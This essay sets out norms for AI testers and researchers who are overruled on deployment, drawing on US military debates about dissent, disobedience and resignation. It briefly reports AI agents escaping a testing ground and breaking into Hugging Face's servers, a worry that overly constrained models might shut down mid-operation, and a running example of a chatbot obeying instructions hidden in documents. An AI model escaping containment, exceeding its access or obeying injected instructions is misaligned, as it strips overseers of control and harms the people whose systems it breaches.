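# When Technical Staff Oppose a Push to Deploy AI: Norms for Advice, Objection, Disclosure and Resignation

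## The problem and the options open to staff

Technical staff are the people in a company or government agency who build, test or assess AI systems but do not make the final decision to deploy them. Deployment means putting a system into use by the public, a customer, a government body or the developer's own staff. The decision usually belongs to an executive, an agency head or an elected leader, who has to weigh the staff's findings against considerations such as a rival's release date, a large contract, a military need or a public promise. The two sides often settle their differences by fixing the system or narrowing its use. Sometimes they can't, and the leader orders deployment even though the staff have tested the system and judge it unsafe for that use.

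The judgment is nearly always about one system in one use. A chatbot that is good enough to draft letters may be too unreliable to summarise intelligence reports, so the same tester can support one deployment and oppose another. The judgment can also be wrong, because tests cover only a small sample of the situations a system will encounter, and testers may know little about what would be lost without the system. In this debate, staff are overruled when someone entitled to decide has heard their advice and rejected it. A tester whose report never got past a middle manager has not been overruled and still has to get a hearing.

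### Three settings

In a government agency, technical staff work under appointed heads who answer to an elected leader. A leader who overrules staff can therefore claim to act for the voters, and a tester who obstructs the decision indirectly obstructs the people who won the election. In this setting, officials at several US agencies raised concerns about tools from Elon Musk's company xAI before the Pentagon agreed in February 2026 to use xAI's chatbot, Grok, in some of its most secretive work, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Agencies Raise Alarms About Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026).

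Staff work under executives who answer to a board and to investors. Many AI companies have a safety team to find and reduce the risks of their models, and some also bring in independent evaluators to test the models or review the company's safety claims. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, and the two sides disagree about why. Kelvin Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the three had violated its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak understood the problem to be how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in after its AI agents escaped a testing ground and broke into the servers of Hugging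 Face, a hub for AI development. He said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

That account matters because Korbak seems to describe as ordinary work the same conduct that OpenAI describes as a breach of its rules on sensitive information. It is not a clear example of leaders overruling staff, because nobody in it describes an attempt to stop a particular deployment.

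A company can also be the party under pressure, when a government customer wants to use its system in ways the company thinks unsafe. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supplied the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use." In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), refused to give up two limits on the use of Claude, one on mass domestic surveillance and one on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved.

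Amodei defended the two limits on different grounds. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly on the ground that current systems are not reliable enough, and to surveillance mainly on the ground that it is incompatible with democratic values. A developer has special standing to speak about reliability, but much less to tell a government which lawful policies are undemocratic. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since Amodei also argued that AI can assemble scattered, individually harmless records into a full picture of anyone's life, and developers may see that sooner than legislators do.

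Amodei conceded that the department was free to choose another contractor, but the department also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic received a letter confirming the designation on March 4, and Amodei announced it the next day in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026). In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. In September a Washington appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority gave weight to the worry that overly constrained models could shut down during a military operation. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands,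 according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In late November, Samuel Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case.

Economists call the party entitled to make a decision the principal and the party that must carry it out the agent. An agency tester is an agent of the elected leadership, and a company researcher is an agent of the executives. A supplier is the customer's agent only to the extent set by their contract, and can decline the next one. These relationships can overlap. If Anthropic's executives had accepted the department's terms, an engineer at the company who thought Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons would have been at odds with both her employer and the government.

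### The range of responses

The table orders the responses by how far each departs from ordinary work. Its examples follow an imaginary tester at a government agency who has found that a chatbot for summarising incoming documents obeys instructions that outsiders hide in those documents. The agency head wants the chatbot running by the end of the month.

| Response | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
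| Private advice | Telling the person who decides, in confidence, what the tests found and what to do about it | The tester briefs the agency head and recommends a two-month delay |
| Recorded objection | Putting the disagreement in writing, where it stays on file. Some organisations have a formal dissent channel for this, an official procedure that owes staff a reply | The tester files a memo advising against approval, with the failed tests attached |
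| Open refusal | Declining a specific task, saying so, and accepting the consequences while staying in the job | The tester will not sign the approval form and tells the agency head why |
| Slow-rolling | Covertly delaying an order while appearing to carry it out | The tester schedules needless extra tests so that the deadline passes |
| Lawful disclosure | Giving information to someone the law entitles to receive it, such as a regulator, a legislature or an inspector general (a US agency's internal watchdog) | The tester sends the results to the inspector general |
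| Leak | Giving confidential information to the press or public without authority | The tester sends the results to a newspaper |
| Quiet resignation | Leaving over the disagreement without publicly saying so | The tester takes another job and mentions only the shorter commute |
| Resignation in protest | Leaving and publicly giving the disagreement as the reason | The tester quits and tells reporters that the chatbot is unfit for this work |

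The responses are ordered by how far they depart from a normal working day, which is a poor guide to whether they are acceptable. Slow-rolling comes fourth because the tester still turns up and seems to be doing the job. Yet it is the only response that works by deceiving the person who gave the instruction, and someone who would defend a public resignation might well condemn it. Lawful disclosure comes later, though it has legal backing. A leak can involve the same document as a lawful disclosure and differ only in who receives it.

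Writers on the military have drawn up similar lists. When a US attack on Iran seemed possible in 2007, the journalist Fred Kaplan asked whether generals who opposed it should disobey, rally resistance from within, resign in protest, retire quietly, or salute and carry out the mission. Staff who object and then do the work have also made a choice, and it is the one their superiors expect.

Kaplan proposed that, in the most extreme circumstances, the generals should arrange for congressional committees to summon them and ask awkward questions. At the final hour they should threaten to leave together, and then do it if the threat failed. The pseudonymous military blogger Charlie (2007), in *Resign, Retire, Renounce*, found this reasonable and suggested that the generals could go further by standing firm and waiting for the president to fire them. Neither side would then breach the constitution,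 and the civilians would have to act on their own conviction. Charlie admitted that this was close to impossible in practice. Unlike someone who resigns, an objector who openly refuses stays in the job and leaves the next move to the leader.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert O. Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970) divides people's responses to a failing firm, organisation or country into exit, which means leaving, and voice, which means speaking up to get the problem fixed. Loyalty can make a person more likely to stay and speak up. Most of the responses in the table are forms of voice, some more forceful than others. Quiet resignation is exit alone, while resignation in protest combines exit and voice. Slow-rolling is neither, because the tester stays and the leader learns nothing about the objection.

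Hirschman began by asking why the poor service on Nigeria's railways provoked no clamour for reform. As Roger Lowenstein (2025) retells it, the angriest freight customers had switched to private truckers and stopped complaining to the railway. Hirschman saw the same pattern in organisations, where voice weakens when the most valuable members leave. An AI company whose most worried safety researchers can easily find jobs elsewhere may lose them first, and its meetings will then be calmer only because the strongest objectors have gone. Resignation notices also convey little detail, so an executive who reads three of them learns that something is wrong but not which test the model failed.

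By contrast, the possibility of exit strengthens voice. Lowenstein's summary is that voice works only if exit is possible, even in a marriage or business partnership where neither side mentions leaving. A leader risks little by ignoring an objector who has nowhere to go. If the objector can leave, the leader risks losing expertise, delaying the project, unsettling colleagues and perhaps facing questions from reporters. This gives the leader a reason to listen apart from the merits of the argument. The threat depends on whether leaving is believable and whether the leader would miss the person. A junior tester whom the agency could replace in a week has little leverage, which is one reason Kaplan wanted several generals to leave at once. The threat also works only once, since someone who has left won't be at the next meeting.

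A resignation is harder to explain away as a career move when it follows a written record of objections. In *Exit as Voice*, published in The Strategy Bridge, Yvonne Chiu of the US Naval War College argued that officers who leave on principle should state their reasons repeatedly, because silence leaves their motives unclear. Chiu's examples are two generals who opposed US policy on Iraq. Lieutenant General Gregory Newbold retired in 2002 citing family reasons, and four years later publicly regretted not having spoken against the invasion. Major General John Batiste turned down a promotion in 2005 and asked to retire, citing his opposition to the policy and to Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld.

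Hirschman's scheme fits customers better than employees. A shop rarely punishes customers who complain, but an employer may treat a complaint as disloyalty, and the most loyal staff may then keep quiet. The three researchers OpenAI fired said they feared that its communications about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If they are right, even colleagues whose conduct nobody has questioned are less willing to disagree openly.

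Some also object in principle to threatening to resign. In 2014 retired officers, pundits and some members of Congress urged General Martin Dempsey, then the most senior US officer, to resign over President Obama's war policy, and some argued that even a private threat might change the policy. Jim Golby, then an Army major on the Joint Staff, replied in *Beyond the Resignation Debate* (2015) that elected leaders should never have to fear threats from their own military. Golby and the critics agreed that such a threat could work, but disagreed about whether an officer should be able to exert that kind of pressure.

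### Why the norms come from the military

Military officers have faced this problem for longer than AI staff have. They have expert knowledge, many lives are at stake, and they have a legal duty to obey. Under the principle of civilian control, elected and appointed civilians, not officers, make the final decisions on military policy. The principle doesn't settle what officers may do before and after a decision, and Americans have argued about this repeatedly. In 1949 admirals fought the cancellation of an aircraft carrier. During the Vietnam War the Army's chief of staff, General Harold Johnson, considered resigning over a policy he thought was wasting lives, but stayed. In 1997 the head of the Air Force, General Ronald Fogleman, retired early over the punishment of a subordinate.

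Chiu could find no serving general or admiral who had resigned on principle, as distinct from retiring early, in the two decades before 2020. Golby writes that the US military has never had a tradition of resignation. The literature therefore gives many reasons for and against each response but little evidence about what happens when officers try the more drastic ones. Golby also complains that scholars have explained at length what officers must not do but said much less about how to give advice well.

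Golby reports that the share of veterans who thought a senior officer should resign in protest when given an "unwise" order rose from 27 percent in 1999 to 59 percent by 2014. These respondents had already left the service, and an "unwise" order is a much lower bar than an illegal or immoral one.

AI staff can leave their jobs more easily than military officers can. A general who resigns breaks a lifelong tie and gives up future increases in retirement benefits, while a software engineer can often change employers within weeks. By Hirschman's reasoning, AI companies should see more departures and less sustained internal argument than armies do, but threats to leave should also be more believable. Nobody has tested this comparison directly.

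Despite their differences, the military writers Golby and Chiu agree that an officer should not resign over a reasonable disagreement about policy. Golby holds that officers should advise candidly and then carry out lawful orders, because elected leaders have what the political scientist Peter Feaver calls the "right to be wrong." Chiu would allow an officer to resign when a president's actions undermine the foundations of the military as an institution, and counts the 2019 interventions in favour of servicemen in war-crimes cases as an example. An AI tester who wants to apply either rule therefore has to decide whether a dispute over deploying an unsafe system is a reasonable policy disagreement or something more serious.

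## Why officers are expected to accept being overruled

Golby's rule that officers should advise candidly and then carry out lawful orders has been defended on several different grounds. The differences matter when applying the rule outside the military, because a defence that depends on something specific to armies may not hold for software testers.

### The case for deference

The political scientist Samuel Huntington gave the classic defence in *The Soldier and the State* (1957), which US war colleges still teach. Huntington argued that an army exists to serve the state and political direction comes from the top, so each level of command must be able to rely on the level below to obey. If every colonel first decides whether an order is wise, the government can no longer rely on the army to carry out its decisions, however good the colonels' judgment. He concluded that loyalty and obedience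 are "the highest military virtues."

Snider (2008), in *Dissent and Strategic Leadership of the Military Professionals*, summarises the duties Huntington gave to officers. Officers represent the needs of military security inside the government, advise on the likely results of each course of action, and carry out the decision even when it runs "violently counter" to their military judgment. In return, civilians let officers run military affairs by professional standards, and officers stay out of politics. Huntington called this arrangement objective control.

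Huntington also had to explain why the politician's view should prevail over that of an officer who knows more about war. He answered that the officer must accept the politician's "superior political wisdom" as a fact. This is the weakest step in the argument, because many politicians lack such wisdom and their officers can see that.

The historian Richard Kohn (1997) also pointed out, in *An Essay on Civilian Control of the Military*, that the more autonomy officers have, the less control civilians exercise over military affairs. In his view, every military decision belongs in principle to civilians, even the punishment of a sentry who falls asleep on duty, and officers make only the decisions civilians have delegated to them. Kohn wrote that the purpose of the military is "to defend society, not to define it." His reason for civilian control is that military institutions train people to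 care about order and security above all, and a country that let those priorities govern would neglect the other things its citizens want.

Eliot Cohen, another political scientist, describes the proper relationship as an "unequal dialogue," in which both sides argue frankly and the civilian has the last word on anything, including tactics. Cohen thought politicians were nearly always foolish to dictate military action, but he called the degree of intervention "a question of prudence, not principle" (quoted in Maurer 2025, *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis*). A general can therefore tell a president that personally choosing the bombing targets is a bad idea, but not that the president has no right to do it.

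Peter Feaver's argument that civilians have a "right to be wrong" does not depend on Huntington's doubtful premise. Feaver and Kohn set it out in a 2021 article, *Civil-Military Relations in the United States*, which the National Defense University reprints for senior officers. They write that civilian authority comes from the voters, who choose politicians and can remove them, rather than from superior wisdom. An officer who proves that the president made a mistake has therefore not shown that the president had no right to make it. This position is much harder to attack than Huntington's, because evidence of bad judgment doesn't count against it.

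Civilians have the right to be wrong, but officers should raise awkward questions and make sure that civilians hear a contrary opinion while it can still change the decision. Officers should also present workable versions of options they dislike, if only to show the president the difficulties. Feaver and Kohn add that "the generals" seldom agree. In 2006 distinguished officers advised President George W. Bush both for and against sending more troops to Iraq, so he would have overruled some of them whichever he chose.

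Once the president decides, officers are expected to carry out the decision in full. Feaver and Kohn hold that this applies even when nobody consulted the military, provided the order is legal. The rule is softened because voters can punish the politician later and because officers also answer to Congress. Its committees require top officers to promise under oath to give their personal professional opinion when asked, so an overruled general may have to testify that the policy is unwise and then go back to carrying it out.

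### The exception for illegal orders

All these writers agree that an officer must refuse an illegal order. Feaver and Kohn make illegality the only ground for disobedience, and complain that several chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officers, have mistakenly extended the duty to immoral and unethical orders. The military's criminal code does not allow disobedience on those grounds. Feaver and Kohn's practical reason for the limit is that people disagree about what is moral, so if each officer applied a personal standard, no one would know which orders the army would follow.

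The test of legality is also less definite than it sounds. Ghiotto (2025) argues that the legal standard for an unlawful order is vague and overly legalistic, and that a legal justification makes an order appear lawful in a way officers struggle to overcome. An officer who wrongly refuses faces legal, professional and personal consequences, so obeying is safer. Huntington's view also favors obedience, since he thought officers should give considerable weight to the politician's opinion about the law. Maurer doubts that this account fits modern commanders, whose military lawyers may advise that the president's plan is unlawful when no court will consider the question before the operation begins.

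A survey of US troops suggests that those who know they must refuse unlawful orders may not do so in a specific case. In preliminary results carried by Minnesota Lawyer (2025), 69 percent of troops asked without any prompting said they would obey an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city. Troops who first had to think about manifestly unlawful orders were much more likely to refuse. A reminder that shooting civilians violates international law raised willingness to disobey by eight percentage points. *Just follow orders or obey the law?* (Kiowa County Press) adds that fewer troops said they would refuse a specific order, such as one to torture, than recognised the general duty to refuse. These are answers to hypothetical questions, but they give little reason to think that troops will apply the agreed exception for unlawful orders automatically.

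### Feaver's model of obedience

The right to be wrong is a norm for how officers should behave. In his book *Armed Servants*, Feaver also tried to predict how they will behave, using a model borrowed from economics. A civilian principal gives an order and decides how closely to monitor the military agent, who then decides whether to carry out the order or shirk. Shirking here means doing what the agent prefers instead of what the principal ordered, so even a general who works eighteen hours a day to delay an ordered withdrawal is shirking.

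In its simplest form, the model predicts that the agent will comply when

*chance of detection × punishment > gain from shirking.*

Suppose a president orders a general to bring troops home by June, but the general would rather wait until December. In this invented example, keeping the troops in place is worth 20 to the general, and being dismissed for delaying would be a loss of 100 on the same scale. If the White House has a 10 percent chance of noticing deliberate delay, the expected punishment is 0.10 × 100 = 10, which is less than 20, so the general drags out the withdrawal. If the president sends inspectors who raise the chance of detection to 30 percent, the expected punishment rises to 30 and the general complies. The general's choice changes when the chance of detection passes 20 percent.

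The president could instead send no inspectors and threaten a harsher punishment. With a 10 percent chance of detection, any punishment above 200 would deter delay. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* recounts the economist Gary Becker's 1968 finding that the cheapest deterrent combines a tiny chance of detection with an enormous punishment. Presidents can't rely on this, because a popular general is hard to punish. Kohn traces the crisis of 1951, when General Douglas MacArthur kept publicly disagreeing with President Truman's Korean War policy, partly to the fact that MacArthur's reputation overshadowed Truman's. If the general in the example thinks there is only an even chance that the president would dare to act on the inspectors' report, the expected punishment falls to 0.30 × 0.5 × 100 = 15, and the general again gains by delaying.

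The gain from shirking can also grow. If the general believes that leaving by June will get thousands of people killed, staying may be worth 150 to him. He would then lose only 100 even if he were certain to be caught, so no amount of inspection would secure his obedience. Threats of dismissal therefore restrain officers with mild objections but not those who object most strongly. This helps explain why defenders of deference put so much effort into teaching it. Kohn concedes that officers' own discipline and restraint maintain civilian control from day to day.

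In the model, anyone who openly refuses the president is certain to be noticed, so the general in the example would do so only over something worth more than 100. With a 10 percent chance of detection, the general would slow-roll over anything worth more than 10. Open refusal therefore shows the president that the objection is serious, while slow-rolling is worthwhile for objections a tenth as strong and gives the president no information.

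Detection is often hard because much of what the principal knows comes from the agent. Just Security's *What Do Future U.S. Generals Think About Dissent, Disobedience, and Resignation?* gives the example of a US ambassador who falsely told State Department leaders that American troop numbers in Syria were below the White House's cap. It also cites reports that senior generals meant to slow President Trump's withdrawal from Afghanistan.

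Maurer lists several limits of the model. It assumes that people calculate rationally, and it lumps many individuals together as "the military." It leaves out friendships, alliances and reputations, and it fits badly with posts such as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, where the work is partly political. It also doesn't prescribe what a general should do, although Maurer acknowledges that Feaver never intended it to. The formula has no term for whether the order was a good one, so delaying a foolish withdrawal gets the same result as delaying a wise one if the general cares equally about both.

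Maurer has proposed thinking of officers as agents, like lawyers. A lawyer pursues the client's lawful goals even when they seem unwise, but owes candour to the court and may sometimes withdraw from the case. A lawyer for an organisation represents the organisation, not the executive giving instructions, and must act in its interest if an executive is breaking the law in a way likely to do it serious harm. By analogy, a general would serve the presidency, not the person who holds it. The comparison restores the professional duties that the formula lacks, but it gives little help to a general who objects to a lawful order because it is stupid, since the lawyer's duty to act is triggered by a legal violation.

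### The case for disobeying some lawful orders

Andrew Milburn, then a Marine lieutenant colonel, made the best-known case against this consensus in *Breaking Ranks* (2010). He argued that an officer is obliged to disobey a lawful order when it is likely to harm the nation, the military or the officer's subordinates and its likely benefits don't clearly outweigh that harm.

His first argument is that enlisted troops swear to obey the officers appointed over them, while officers swear to support and defend the Constitution and make no promise to obey. Milburn adds that none of the services lists obedience among its core values, although they evaluate officers on a form that includes moral courage. His second argument is that a profession with a code of ethics has to let its members use it. If officers may never act on a moral judgment, he says, they simply execute instructions, and the military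 is a bureaucracy rather than a profession.

Milburn also thinks that officers are a necessary check on politicians, because Congress has not declared war since the Second World War and the Supreme Court may reach a case only after the damage is done. He objects that Cohen's theory rests on four unusually gifted statesmen, among them Lincoln and Churchill, and offers little guidance on what officers should do under a less capable leader. Milburn quotes Feaver's reply that a democracy does not make soldiers responsible for ensuring that politicians do their jobs. He answers that this makes little sense when only officers can prevent a calamity.

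Milburn's main example is the decision in May 2003 by the Coalition Provisional Authority, which governed Iraq after the US invasion, to disband the Iraqi army and other security institutions. Critics blame this for supplying the insurgency with thousands of armed and angry men. Milburn asks readers to assume that the policy was bad and that a reasonable person could have predicted the results, and suggests that commanders would then have been right to refuse. But those assumptions remove the difficulty officers faced in May 2003, when they had to decide without knowing how things would turn out. Some orders that look disastrous to the officers who receive them turn out to be sound, and Milburn does admit that the officer "is always fallible."

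Milburn rejects slow-rolling, or quietly obstructing a decision, partly because the officer may be wrong. When he wrote, the military still barred openly gay people from serving. He imagined that the government lifted the ban and one service chief quietly obstructed the change, while the other chiefs carried it out and showed that it worked. The obstructive chief would have sabotaged a good policy without ever having to defend his decision. An officer who refuses openly gives the superior a chance to reconsider, and if the refusal proves mistaken, it is clear who should answer for it. Milburn therefore defends disobedience only if the officer disobeys openly and accepts the punishment.

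Milburn thinks this condition also answers the fear that generals would start vetoing policy. He argues that generals like being generals, so they will choose carefully the causes for which they would give up their careers. In terms of Feaver's model, he is relying on the severe consequences of open refusal. The argument has some force, but only while those consequences stay severe. If the public came to admire generals who refused, generals would lose less by refusing and would do it more often.

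Kohn called the article "an attack on military professionalism that would unhinge the armed forces." Milburn replied in *When Not to Obey Orders* (2019) that the Marine Corps had since promoted him and given him a command, with no noticeable drop in discipline. One officer's career is a poor test of Kohn's fear, which was about what would happen if many officers thought the same way. Milburn also wrote there that challenging the executive on policy is the job of Congress, not military leaders. That is hard to reconcile with his hope, stated in the same article, that he would have refused to disband the Iraqi army.

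Maurer challenges civilians' right to be wrong on different grounds. The standard theory addresses the danger that an army will threaten the society it is supposed to protect, and it assumes that civilian leaders are on society's side. Maurer considers the case in which elected leaders use security as a pretext to order troops to act against citizens' rights. Obedience then protects civilian control but damages civil liberties, and the officer has sworn to defend a Constitution that provides for both. Maurer proposes that Congress write a limited legal protection for officers who defy orders in such extreme circumstances, rather than leave generals free to judge these cases themselves, because civilians gave them a narrow technical job and they are poorly equipped to rule on constitutional questions.

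### Means, morality and policy

Milburn and Kohn disagree partly because they treat different disputes as one. *What Discord Follows* (Cohn, Margulies and Robinson, 2019) separates disagreements over means, morality and the policy itself.

In a disagreement over means, the officer accepts the goal but thinks the order will not achieve it. General Mark Milley, then the Army's chief of staff, gave an example in which he tells an officer to seize Hill 101 to destroy the enemy, but the officer finds the enemy on Hill 102. Milley wanted that officer to go to Hill 102, and called this "disciplined disobedience." Armies call the underlying doctrine mission command. Hardly anyone objects to it, because the superior has stated the purpose, the officer can see something the superior can't, and there may be no time to ask.

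Most of Milburn's own acts of disobedience were of this kind. As a battalion commander in Iraq, he let his companies give fuel to their Iraqi police partners so they could patrol, despite an order meant to force Iraq's own supply system to start working. While coordinating the evacuation of US citizens from Libya, he sent personnel into the country against orders because he thought only they could guide people through the chaos at Tripoli airport. The fuel case is more doubtful, because his decision may have defeated the order's purpose.

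A moral disagreement is one in which the order would work but the officer thinks it is wrong. Milburn says he would have refused to use interrogation methods he regarded as torture, even with civilian approval. Cohn and colleagues think most people would accept that conscience has to override a lawful order at some point, but nobody has found a reliable way of saying where that point is. Cohn and colleagues also note that nobody lets officers break rules against discrimination because their personal morality permits discrimination, so "I thought it was wrong" can't be a sufficient defence.

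In a policy disagreement, an officer thinks the goal is mistaken or against the national interest. Milburn treats this as the Hill 101 story on a larger scale, arguing that if officers may depart from a task to serve a purpose, they may sometimes have to work out what the higher purpose is. Cohn and colleagues answer that the comparison fails when civilian leaders set the goals. The officer on Hill 102 is still serving a purpose chosen by someone with authority, while an officer who rejects the president's war aims has substituted a different purpose. Urgency is also rarely an excuse, because a general in Washington usually has time to ask what the president wants.

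Cohn and colleagues give further reasons for treating this as the hardest kind of disobedience to justify. Officers know more than politicians about whether an attack will succeed, but they have no special knowledge of whether the country should fight, which depends on what its citizens value and are willing to sacrifice. Officers will also disagree with one another about it. Some will think Congress has neglected a war, and others that Congress has considered and accepted it. An officer who enforces one of these views gives it more weight than the votes of millions who hold another. The same reasoning would extend to military budgets and purchases, where the armed forces have interests of their own. Cohn and colleagues point out that militaries have staged coups to protect such interests while claiming to defend the nation.

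Cohn and colleagues object to officers who stay in post and disobey. They do not object in the same way to an officer who argues against the policy or resigns over it. Other writers do, and Feaver, the retired general James Dubik and Snider have debated whether resignation puts improper pressure on civilians.

Under their scheme, a determined objector can often choose which category an order falls into. Disbanding the Iraqi army was a policy, but an officer could have called it a poor means to a stable Iraq, or an immoral risk to the soldiers who would face the insurgency. One check is to ask whether better facts about what the order will do would settle the disagreement. If so, the officer's expertise counts for a great deal. If the two sides would still disagree after agreeing on all the facts, the officer is asking for authority over the goal.

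### Judging an act of dissent

The sociologist James Burk takes a middle position, which Snider discusses and largely accepts. Burk argues that we can hold people responsible for what they do only if they have some freedom in doing it, so officers need some moral autonomy even to obey well. He calls obedience of this kind "responsible obedience" and contrasts it with blind obedience, in which the officer exercises no judgment that anyone could praise or blame.

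Burk then identifies two kinds of defective action that he would protect: using discretion to do something morally wrong, and using it to do something that superiors explicitly did not authorise. Milburn seems to have done the second as a lieutenant in Mogadishu, when he had his platoon hand out food to a district cut off by a hostile militia, although his orders forbade giving anything to the local population. Burk does not say that such actions are right, but he argues that an army that stamped out every one of them would also stamp out the judgment it relies on. Snider finds the argument compelling but calls the protected space "a narrow space, indeed." Burk rejects both Huntington's ranking of obedience above all else and a general licence to disobey, but an officer cannot tell in advance from his theory whether a particular refusal would be protected.

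Snider lists considerations for an officer thinking of dissenting in public. He was responding to the "Revolt of the Generals" in 2006, when six retired generals publicly attacked the conduct of the Iraq war and the civilians in charge of it, especially Rumsfeld. He asks how dissent affects the trust that the military depends on from the public, civilian leaders and its own junior leaders, and deliberately sets aside whether the generals were right about the war.

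The table gives Snider's five factors. The last column applies them to Gregory Newbold, the general who regretted his silence before the invasion and became one of the six. These verdicts are illustrative, since Snider doesn't assess the generals individually.

| Factor | Question for the dissenter | Newbold in 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | How much does the issue matter to the nation's security? | A great deal, since the country was at war |
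| Expertise | Does it fall within a military professional's knowledge? | Partly: the conduct of the war did, but the decision to go to war much less so |
| Sacrifice | What does the dissenter give up? | Little by then, as he had already left |
| Timing | Did the dissent come as soon as the officer saw the need? | No, it came more than three years after the invasion |
| Consistency | Does it fit the officer's earlier conduct and beliefs? | Fairly well: by his own account he had objected inside the military before the war |

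Snider does not weight the factors and says no single one is likely to be decisive. He treats the effect on junior leaders as especially important, because officers and sergeants who learn that their generals never believed in the war may become cynical about the profession. Delay makes this worse. He argues that officers should dissent at once if something deserves it, and that a gap of months or years leads people to look for hidden motives. He nevertheless thought all six generals were forthright and had no ulterior motives.

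Sacrifice, timing and consistency help an audience judge whether to trust a dissenter's motives, but a sincere officer can still be mistaken. Expertise bears most directly on whether to believe the objection. Snider says that officers are morally bound to speak up about matters such as how many troops a plan needs. A belief that it is wrong to use an army in a way that will "break" it may be only a personal value. He admits that the boundary is unclear even to the profession, and that the Army found immense confusion when it tried to map its expertise in 2002.

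### What officers say they would do

Officers are much less committed to deference than the theorists are. Between August 2020 and May 2021, a researcher writing for Just Security ran an anonymous online survey at three of the five US war colleges, which educate most of the country's future generals and admirals. Of the approximately 1,200 US officers studying at the three colleges, 221 (18.4 percent) responded. They were lieutenant colonels, colonels and naval officers of equivalent rank, with about twenty years of service, and roughly 74 percent came from the Army.

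Just over 87 percent of respondents accepted that a senior officer can disobey a lawful civilian order and still be loyal to a higher good. Slightly more than a third thought such situations could create a compelling moral obligation to disobey and resign publicly. About 60 percent agreed that, for an officer who disobeys or resigns, changing the decision matters more than any harm to civil-military relations.

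The researcher also asked what officers would consider doing, before resigning or being fired, if a civilian kept rejecting their advice against an immoral and potentially catastrophic decision. Officers could choose more than one answer. About 66 percent would go around the chain of command, roughly 35 percent would slow-roll the decision, and about one in five would take active steps to undermine it. Milburn had found something similar in a much smaller group, 20 senior officers he questioned at the Marine Corps War College in January 2010. All of them said they would disobey a lawful order in some circumstances, and a third favoured indirect methods such as leaking and slow-rolling. Much of the profession's future leadership would apparently consider such indirect methods, which Milburn condemns even though he is the profession's best-known advocate of disobedience.

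Officers distinguished more between cases when they responded to specific scenarios. About 55 percent said they were likely or very likely to resign if a civilian superior tried to use the military for one faction during domestic unrest, and 36 percent said the same about an unnecessary war with unachievable aims, a scenario modelled on Iraq in 2003. Officers were more tolerant of civilians' mistakes about war than of their attempts to make the military partisan, which is roughly the direction Cohn and colleagues favour. Still, 36 percent is a large share, since every traditional account leaves the decision to go to war to civilians. Most of those who would resign preferred to do so quietly.

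The 87 percent figure calls for caution. The question quoted Milley on disobeying a specific task to accomplish a higher purpose, then asked whether a similar argument applied to senior officers who receive immoral but lawful orders from civilians. Milley's remark was about means, as the Hill 101 story shows, so the question attached the authority of the country's top officer to a much more contentious claim. The article also reports the result as covering "immoral or unwise" orders, although the question mentions only immoral ones. An officer who agreed might still think that officers should obey an order that is merely unwise.

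Officers with strong views on disobedience were probably more likely to answer the survey. If every officer who ignored it disagreed with the statement, the 87 percent would fall to about 16 percent of the students at the three colleges. That is an extreme assumption, but the survey can't rule it out. Two colleges did not take part, and the dean of one that did asked the researcher not to name it, for fear of political reprisals. The colleges also barred analysis by party, sex or race, so nobody can tell whether opposition to President Trump, who was in office for the first half of the survey, explains some of the answers. The researcher found no appreciable difference between the Army and the other services.

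The questionnaire directed officers to a primer, *Frameworks for Dissent and Principled Resignation in the US Military* (2020), and asked them to rank three positions on dissent. The first opened with a sentence almost word for word from Milburn's article. In the scenarios, respondents were to assume that the orders were lawful and to have "high confidence" that their own assessment was correct. Real officers have to act without that assurance, and the chance that the expert is mistaken is one of the main reasons for letting someone else decide.

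## Whether the same rule binds staff at AI companies and agencies

Any expert can be mistaken, which is a reason to let someone else decide, and that reason applies to software testers as much as to generals. Feaver's argument that civilian leaders have a "right to be wrong" applies in fewer cases, because that right comes from elections and so depends on who gives the order.

### The settings compared

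The table compares a military officer with a tester of AI systems in a government agency, a researcher in an AI company, and a company that sells its AI system to the government.

| | Military officer | Agency tester | Company researcher | Company as supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The president and appointed civilians, who answer to voters | An agency head appointed by an elected leader | Executives, who answer to a board | The government decides how to run its operations, and the company decides what to sell |
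| Who bears most of the harm | Troops and people in the war zone | People the agency serves | Users and bystanders, many with no link to the company | Troops, and people the system targets or watches |
| What binds the party objecting | An oath to the Constitution and a criminal code | The same oath, and civil service rules | An employment contract | The sales contract |
| How easily they can leave | With difficulty | Freely, though few other employers offer the same work | Easily | When the contract allows |
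| Who can correct a mistake | Voters, Congress and, slowly, the courts | Voters, Congress, the courts and an inspector general | The board, regulators, courts and customers, often after release | Another supplier, Congress or the courts |

The officers' rule fits agency testers best, because an agency head's authority comes indirectly from an election and several outside bodies can undo a bad decision. But an agency can tolerate more open refusal than an army can. A tester who won't sign an approval form commits no crime, the agency head can usually sign it instead, and the dispute doesn't take place in combat. The case against slow-rolling is as strong as in the military, because staff who quietly stall are deceiving an agency head who acts for the voters.

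Agency staff also have some legal protection when they speak in public, though less than other citizens. Courts weigh an employee's interest in speaking on a matter of public concern against the government's interest in running its services efficiently, as Judge Rita Lin describes in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). They use the same test when the government cancels a contractor's contract. The First Amendment doesn't restrain private employers, so a company researcher has to rely on the employment contract and whatever whistleblower laws apply.

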